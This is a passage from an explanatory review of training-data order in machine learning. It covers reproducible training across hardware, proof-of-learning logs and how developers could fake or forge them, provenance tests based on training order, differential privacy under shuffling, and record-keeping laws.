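Getting the same bits on different kinds of hardware is harder. Donaghy and colleagues had to fix the sequence of every sum and use the same rounding rule for combined multiplications and additions. They also had to treat extremely small numbers as zero everywhere, because Apple's GPUs do. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so it does not matter how the hardware divides the work. They compared the speed of this system with ordinary PyTorch, in tokens per second:

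| Training code | 8 GPUs | 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit numbers | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| Reproducible, 16-bit numbers | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit numbers | 42,100 | 217,500 |

Donaghy and colleagues summarize the slowdown as about fivefold, comparing the last row with the first on 48 GPUs. With the same number format, reproducible training was 12 times slower than PyTorch on 8 GPUs and about 9 times slower on 48. The gap was smaller on 48 GPUs partly because PyTorch lost more efficiency on the cluster's slow network. The actual run also computed a digital fingerprint of the training state at every step, which reduced its speed to 169,400 tokens per second, about a seventh of PyTorch's.

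The relative slowdown may be smaller for larger models. *Verde* (2025) tested the same library of operations and found a smaller relative slowdown for Llama models with a billion or more weights than for a model with 66 million.

### Published data orders

Donaghy and colleagues name OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia as projects that release their training data and recipe along with the weights. To study order using such a release, researchers must also be able to work out which examples the model trained on at each step. Published work shows that this is possible for most Pythia models and for at least part of OLMo 2's training.

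Nishida and colleagues measured influence in Pythia using samples from the actual training data between successive checkpoints. They also used the order to test their method, which treats all the examples between two checkpoints as if the model had processed them at the first one. They needed the recorded order to calculate exact influence values for the original data, which they did by retraining the smallest Pythia model over three intervals of 1,000 steps and saving the weights at every step. The method's estimates had a correlation of 0.62 with the exact values early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 near the end.

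Researchers who know the order of a training run can also change one thing and keep the rest of the run the same. Banaei and colleagues' insertion experiment depended on repeating the final stage of OLMo 2 1B's training in the developers' order. Donaghy and colleagues used OPEN-1B's order to train a second model in ordinary PyTorch with 16-bit numbers. After 400 billion tokens, the two models' losses differed by about 0.2. Both had trained on the same sequences at every step, so the difference came from the arithmetic. Replaying a published order can also provide evidence that a developer trained a model as claimed.

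## What training order can prove to an auditor

The training order is relevant to four questions an auditor might ask: whether a developer trained a model on the declared data, whether one model derives from another, whether a particular example was used in training, and whether a promised level of privacy holds.

### Replaying parts of a run

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a log that lets developers prove they trained a model. They designed it for cases of theft, since a thief can copy the final weights but not the training steps that led to them. The log contains the weights saved every $k$ steps, the indices of the examples in each batch, a digital fingerprint of each batch, and settings such as the learning rate. The developer encrypts the log for the auditor, signs it and can publish it with a timestamp.

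The auditor first tests whether the starting weights look random. The auditor then picks the intervals between saves in each epoch where the weights changed most. For each interval, the auditor loads the weights saved at the start, trains on the recorded batches, and compares the result with the next saved weights. The log passes if the distance between them stays below a threshold that allows for rounding differences.

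Replaying the whole run would not work, because the rounding differences add up. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and then repeated the training with the same starting weights and batches. They measured the error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained networks:

| Replay | Error |
|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 |
| All 200 epochs | 0.955 |
| All 200 epochs, with deterministic operations | 0.569 |

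After a full replay, the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated network.

Saving the weights once per epoch kept the error well below that level, and many developers do this anyway. But each epoch is then a single interval, so checking one interval per epoch means repeating all the training. Saving ten times per epoch cuts the auditor's work to a tenth but takes ten times the storage. The auditor still needs nearly the whole dataset, because over 200 epochs almost every example appears in some replayed interval.

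### How a log can be faked

Jia and colleagues argue that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computation as training. Later researchers found cheaper ways to fake a log, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, summarize:

- **Chosen starting weights.** The weights pass the test for randomness but lie conveniently close to the final ones.
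- **Designed batches.** Artificial or carefully reordered examples push the weights in a chosen direction, as in the order attacks.
- **Gluing.** The log joins the start of one run to the end of another and hides what the second run trained on before the join.
- **Interpolation.** Invented checkpoints divide a suspicious jump into small steps.

Proof-of-learning also has a narrower purpose than auditing data. It is meant to stop a thief who lacks the training record and wants to use less computation than the original run. A developer who wants to hide some of the data has the full record and may be willing to use more computation.

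### An order derived from the data

To stop such a developer, Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from the dataset. The code computes a hash of every example, then hashes the list of hashes together with a 32-bit number the developer chooses. This seed determines the starting weights and the training order. Changing one letter in one document therefore produces a completely different order.

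Deriving the training order and starting weights from the dataset makes designed batches impractical. To build an example that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, the developer needs to know the weights at the step where it will be used, but adding the example changes both the order and the starting weights. The scheme also ties a log to one dataset. If the saved weights fit the order derived from the declared data, finding a second dataset whose own derived order fits equally well should take an infeasible amount of guessing, though Choi and colleagues do not claim to prove this.

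The 32-bit number lets developers run the same data with several seeds, but it also gives them 4.3 billion orders to choose from. An auditor could remove this choice by supplying the number after the developer has committed to the data.

### Recent memorization as a check

The auditor also needs a test that takes little computation to check whether the saved weights fit the declared order. Choi and colleagues use the recency effect for this. They measure memorization of an example as the average loss on held-out texts minus the loss on that example. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and in three Pythia models, average memorization of a block of data was generally highest at the checkpoint just after training on that block, and then faded.

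An auditor can compute these losses for a small sample of each block and check whether the peaks come in the right places. Choi and colleagues sampled 1% of the data and estimated that their new checks required 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The test can show which block an example was in but can't confirm its position within the block.

The same measurements put an upper limit on how much of a block the developer could have skipped. The auditor measures how much the memorization of each text rises between the checkpoints before and after the block, then finds the level that separates the lowest 10% of held-out texts from the rest. Skipped texts should behave like held-out texts, so about 10% of them should also fall below that level. If only 2% of the block's texts do, the developer skipped at most about $2/10 = 20\%$ of the block. If the developer had skipped half of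 the same block, about 6% of its texts would fall below the level, and the limit would be 60%. In the GPT-2 tests, this limit distinguished complete blocks from blocks with as little as 5% missing.

| Deception | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Gluing two runs | A large jump in the weights, and no memorization of blocks before the join |
| Interpolated checkpoints | Memorization doesn't peak after the declared blocks |
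| Skipped data | Too many declared texts with a small rise in memorization |
| Undeclared extra data | An unusually large weight change, and a replay that doesn't match |

Undeclared data is the hardest to detect, because the auditor can't measure memorization of unknown texts. Adding 5% computer code to one block of web text didn't visibly change the memorization test, but replaying the block revealed the addition. The auditor has to choose the right blocks to replay, though. Five random replays miss every block with extra data about 3% of the time if half of the blocks contain it, but 72% of the time if only one of 18 does.

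Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition to a few blocks, so it can't yet find a handful of copyrighted documents or the examples that plant a backdoor. Memorization also seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. The hashing scheme does not cover reinforcement learning, because its training data does not exist when the run begins.

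### Recognizing a model by its training order

A developer may suspect that another company's model derives from its own. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, test for this with the order of the developer's training data:

1. The developer samples texts from its training data and notes when each one came up.
2. It obtains the log-likelihood that the suspect model gives to each text.
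3. It ranks the texts by likelihood and by position, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings.

Because of the recency effect, a model derived from the developer's model should give slightly higher likelihoods to texts that came later in training. If the developer shuffled the texts at random before training, every training order is equally likely to match an unrelated model's ranking of them by likelihood. With four texts, an unrelated model's ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the training order exactly. The same reasoning gives an exact p-value for any number of texts, whatever they contain.

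Some texts are easy for any model to predict, which adds noise. Subtracting an unrelated reference model's log-likelihood for each text removes much of this noise, and doing so reduced the number of tokens needed by about a factor of ten. The correlations were typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many texts. For a p-value of $10^{-8}$, a correlation of 0.1 requires about 3,150 texts, and 0.01 requires about 315,000.

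Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models fine-tuned from Pythia, using 100,000 tokens for each test, and 12 fine-tuned from OLMo, using 5 million. The p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ for 25 of the Pythia models and below $10^{-4}$ for every OLMo model. The other four Pythia models all had 1.4 billion weights. Fine-tuning had badly damaged three of them, raising their loss on pretraining text from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. The Pythia results are surprisingly strong for so few tokens. If the texts were 64 tokens long, as in the tests on unmodified models, a p-value of $10^{-8}$ would require a correlation of about 0.14.

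The order of early training examples can remain detectable for a long time. A test could still detect the order of OLMo's first epoch after another 544 billion tokens of training, although by then it needed 64 million tokens to do so. For a later OLMo version trained on 2.3 trillion further tokens, the test needed 256 million.

The test can also check a developer's claims about its training data. The documentation for one Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights describes training on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but the model's likelihoods matched the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$.

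A low p-value shows that the suspect model is connected to the recorded order, but not necessarily that its weights were copied. A model that someone else trained from scratch in the same published order could also produce a low p-value. A dishonest accuser could invent an order after seeing the suspect model's likelihoods, so the developer needs to have committed to its order before the suspect model existed. Developers who don't want to disclose all their data could reveal the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

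### Identifying text without access to the model

When only the text is available, as with posts from a suspected bot, the evidence is weaker. One method by Kuditipudi and colleagues counts how many eight-token phrases in the text also occur in each training batch and correlates the counts with the batch order. For text from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the median p-values were:

| Training after the last batch in the index | 1.28 million tokens of text | 19.2 million tokens |
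|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.26 | 0.044 |
| 43,000 steps | 0.56 | 0.29 |

This amount of text might come from a whole platform but not from one bot's posts.

Another method needs far less text but more computation. The developer retrains the last part of the run on several new shuffles and checks whether the text is unusually likely under the original model compared with the retrained ones. For tiny models trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training gave p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens. The test lost its power when the suspect had fine-tuned the model on 1% as many documents as the original run used.

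For larger models, Kuditipudi and colleagues used three released versions of OLMo 2 that were trained on the final 50 billion tokens in different orders. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.006 for the 1-billion-weight model and 0.001 for the 7-billion-weight model. These p-values overstate the evidence because each comparison estimated the usual spread of scores from only two reshuffled models. If the scores follow a bell curve, unrelated text would give values this low about 12–15% of the time. Strong evidence would require more reshuffled models.

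### Forged batches

Someone may ask a developer to remove their data from a model, for instance under European privacy law. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that neither the model's weights nor a replayable training log can prove that training did not use a particular example.

Different batches can produce the same update, even in a model with one weight. If each example has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-x)^2$, where $w$ is the weight and $x$ is the target, the gradient of a batch is $w$ minus the average target. A batch with targets 1 and 3 gives the same update as a batch with targets 0 and 4. A developer who trained on the first batch could record the second in the log, and an auditor who replayed the log would get the same weight.

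Thudi and colleagues call this forging. For a neural network, the developer samples many batches that leave out the unwanted example and keeps the one whose update is closest to the original update. Proof-of-learning gives little protection, because the developer already has the true log and only needs to replace the batches that contained the example. The model's weights do not change. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a claim to have removed data can refer only to the procedure the developer followed, and outsiders must be able to check that procedure.

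A committed order makes forging much harder. Choi and colleagues point out that altering the dataset would change its hash and therefore the required order, which the forged log would not follow. Random sampling alone gives no such protection. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) notes in its mathematical analysis of forging that the forger works from the actual batches, so it doesn't matter how the developer sampled them. Even a committed list of hashes rules out only exact copies, since a document with one changed letter has a different hash.

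### How closely a forgery can match

Forged updates usually differ slightly from the real ones, so an auditor might detect them with a strict threshold. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced the same update. An auditor can check them efficiently at a saved checkpoint, and the conditions held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled. Baluta proposes the test for copyright disputes between artists and AI companies.

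This approach requires a replay with no error at all. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider that unrealistic when the auditor doesn't have the original hardware. They replayed single steps of a small digit classifier on two kinds of GPU and measured the distance between the recorded and the recomputed weights:

| Operations | Same kind of GPU | Other kind of GPU |
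|---|---|---|
| Normal | About $10^{-8}$ | About $10^{-7}$ |
| Deterministic | 0 | About $10^{-6}$ |

An auditor who set the threshold at $10^{-8}$ after testing only one GPU would reject an honest log from the other.

The known forging methods still produced much larger errors than honest replays in most cases. When Suliman and colleagues replaced every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error with 32-bit numbers and with one 16-bit format. With bfloat16, a less precise format, it was about 100 times the largest honest error. When they used bfloat16 and replaced only one example in a batch of 100, the error was sometimes no larger than that of an honest replay.

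Forging was harder early in training and worked best on examples that the model already predicted well, because their gradients were small. In a run of many epochs, the forger has to replace the example every time it comes up, and one bad match can expose the forgery. In single-pass training, the auditor has only one chance to catch a bad match. Large language models also commonly use low-precision numbers and large batches, which make forging easier, but the largest model in these tests had only 5.7 million weights.

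An exact forgery may be possible in principle. Suliman and colleagues show that finding one for a simple network means solving a system of linear equations, which can have infinitely many solutions. But a solution must also be valid data, such as an image with pixel values from 0 to 255. They conjecture, but do not prove, that finding a valid solution is computationally infeasible. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes defences against two known forging methods. These defences are part of a system of zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about training without revealing the data.

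### Privacy guarantees under shuffling

Differential privacy limits how much an observer can learn about any one example. Removing the example can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. That factor is 2.7 when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and 20 when $\varepsilon$ is 3. The usual training method, DP-SGD, caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update.

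Random batches strengthen the privacy guarantee because the observer doesn't know which batch contains a given example. How much they help depends on how the code draws the batches. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) compares ordinary shuffling with Poisson subsampling, in which every example has the same independent chance of entering each batch.

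Suppose there are 100 batches per epoch and each example has a 1% chance of entering each batch under Poisson subsampling. About 37% of the examples then miss the whole epoch, as in sampling with replacement. If the noise were too weak to hide anything, an observer of every update would always detect an example under shuffling but only 63% of the time under Poisson subsampling. This difference almost disappears over ten epochs, but shuffled batches, unlike Poisson batches, are still not independent. Evidence that an example was absent from 99 of them is also evidence that it was in the hundredth.

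Developers often shuffle the data but report the guarantee for Poisson subsampling. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis of shuffling from one epoch to several. They calculated lower bounds on the true $\varepsilon$ and found substantial gaps between these and the Poisson figures. A published guarantee can therefore overstate the privacy that the training provided. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) describes the same practice in state-of-the-art implementations and audits the actual leakage. To compare the schemes fairly, the paper models removing an example as blanking it out, which keeps the dataset the same size.

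One correction is to use Poisson subsampling in the training code too. This is awkward because the batch size varies. If each of 50,000 examples has a 1% chance of being included, a batch contains 500 examples on average, with a standard deviation of 22. Chua and colleagues developed a way to implement Poisson subsampling at scale with parallel computing. However, *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* reports that its main worst-case limits for shuffling also apply to Poisson subsampling, up to constant factors. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), many large implementations still use shuffling because it is more efficient.

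A record of the batches would show an auditor which scheme the developer used. If every batch has the same size and every example appears once per epoch, the privacy guarantee for Poisson sampling does not apply. But the record also reveals which batch contained each example, so random batches no longer give extra protection against anyone who reads it. Jagielski and colleagues' attacker, who knew the exact batch order, could still detect examples long after their last use. The developer therefore has to keep the order secret from everyone except a trusted auditor. Private training may also weaken the memorization that Choi and colleagues' checks rely on, but they leave this question open.

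### What record-keeping rules require

Recent disclosure rules focus on what the training data contains. The European Union's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, requires developers to document the training process and the type, origin and selection of the data. California's AB 2013, which applies from January 2026, requires a public summary of the datasets, including when the developer first used each one. These first-use dates give a rough order of the datasets but not of individual examples. As enacted, neither law explicitly requires developers to keep the seeds, batch contents or intermediate checkpoints that an auditor would need to replay a run.
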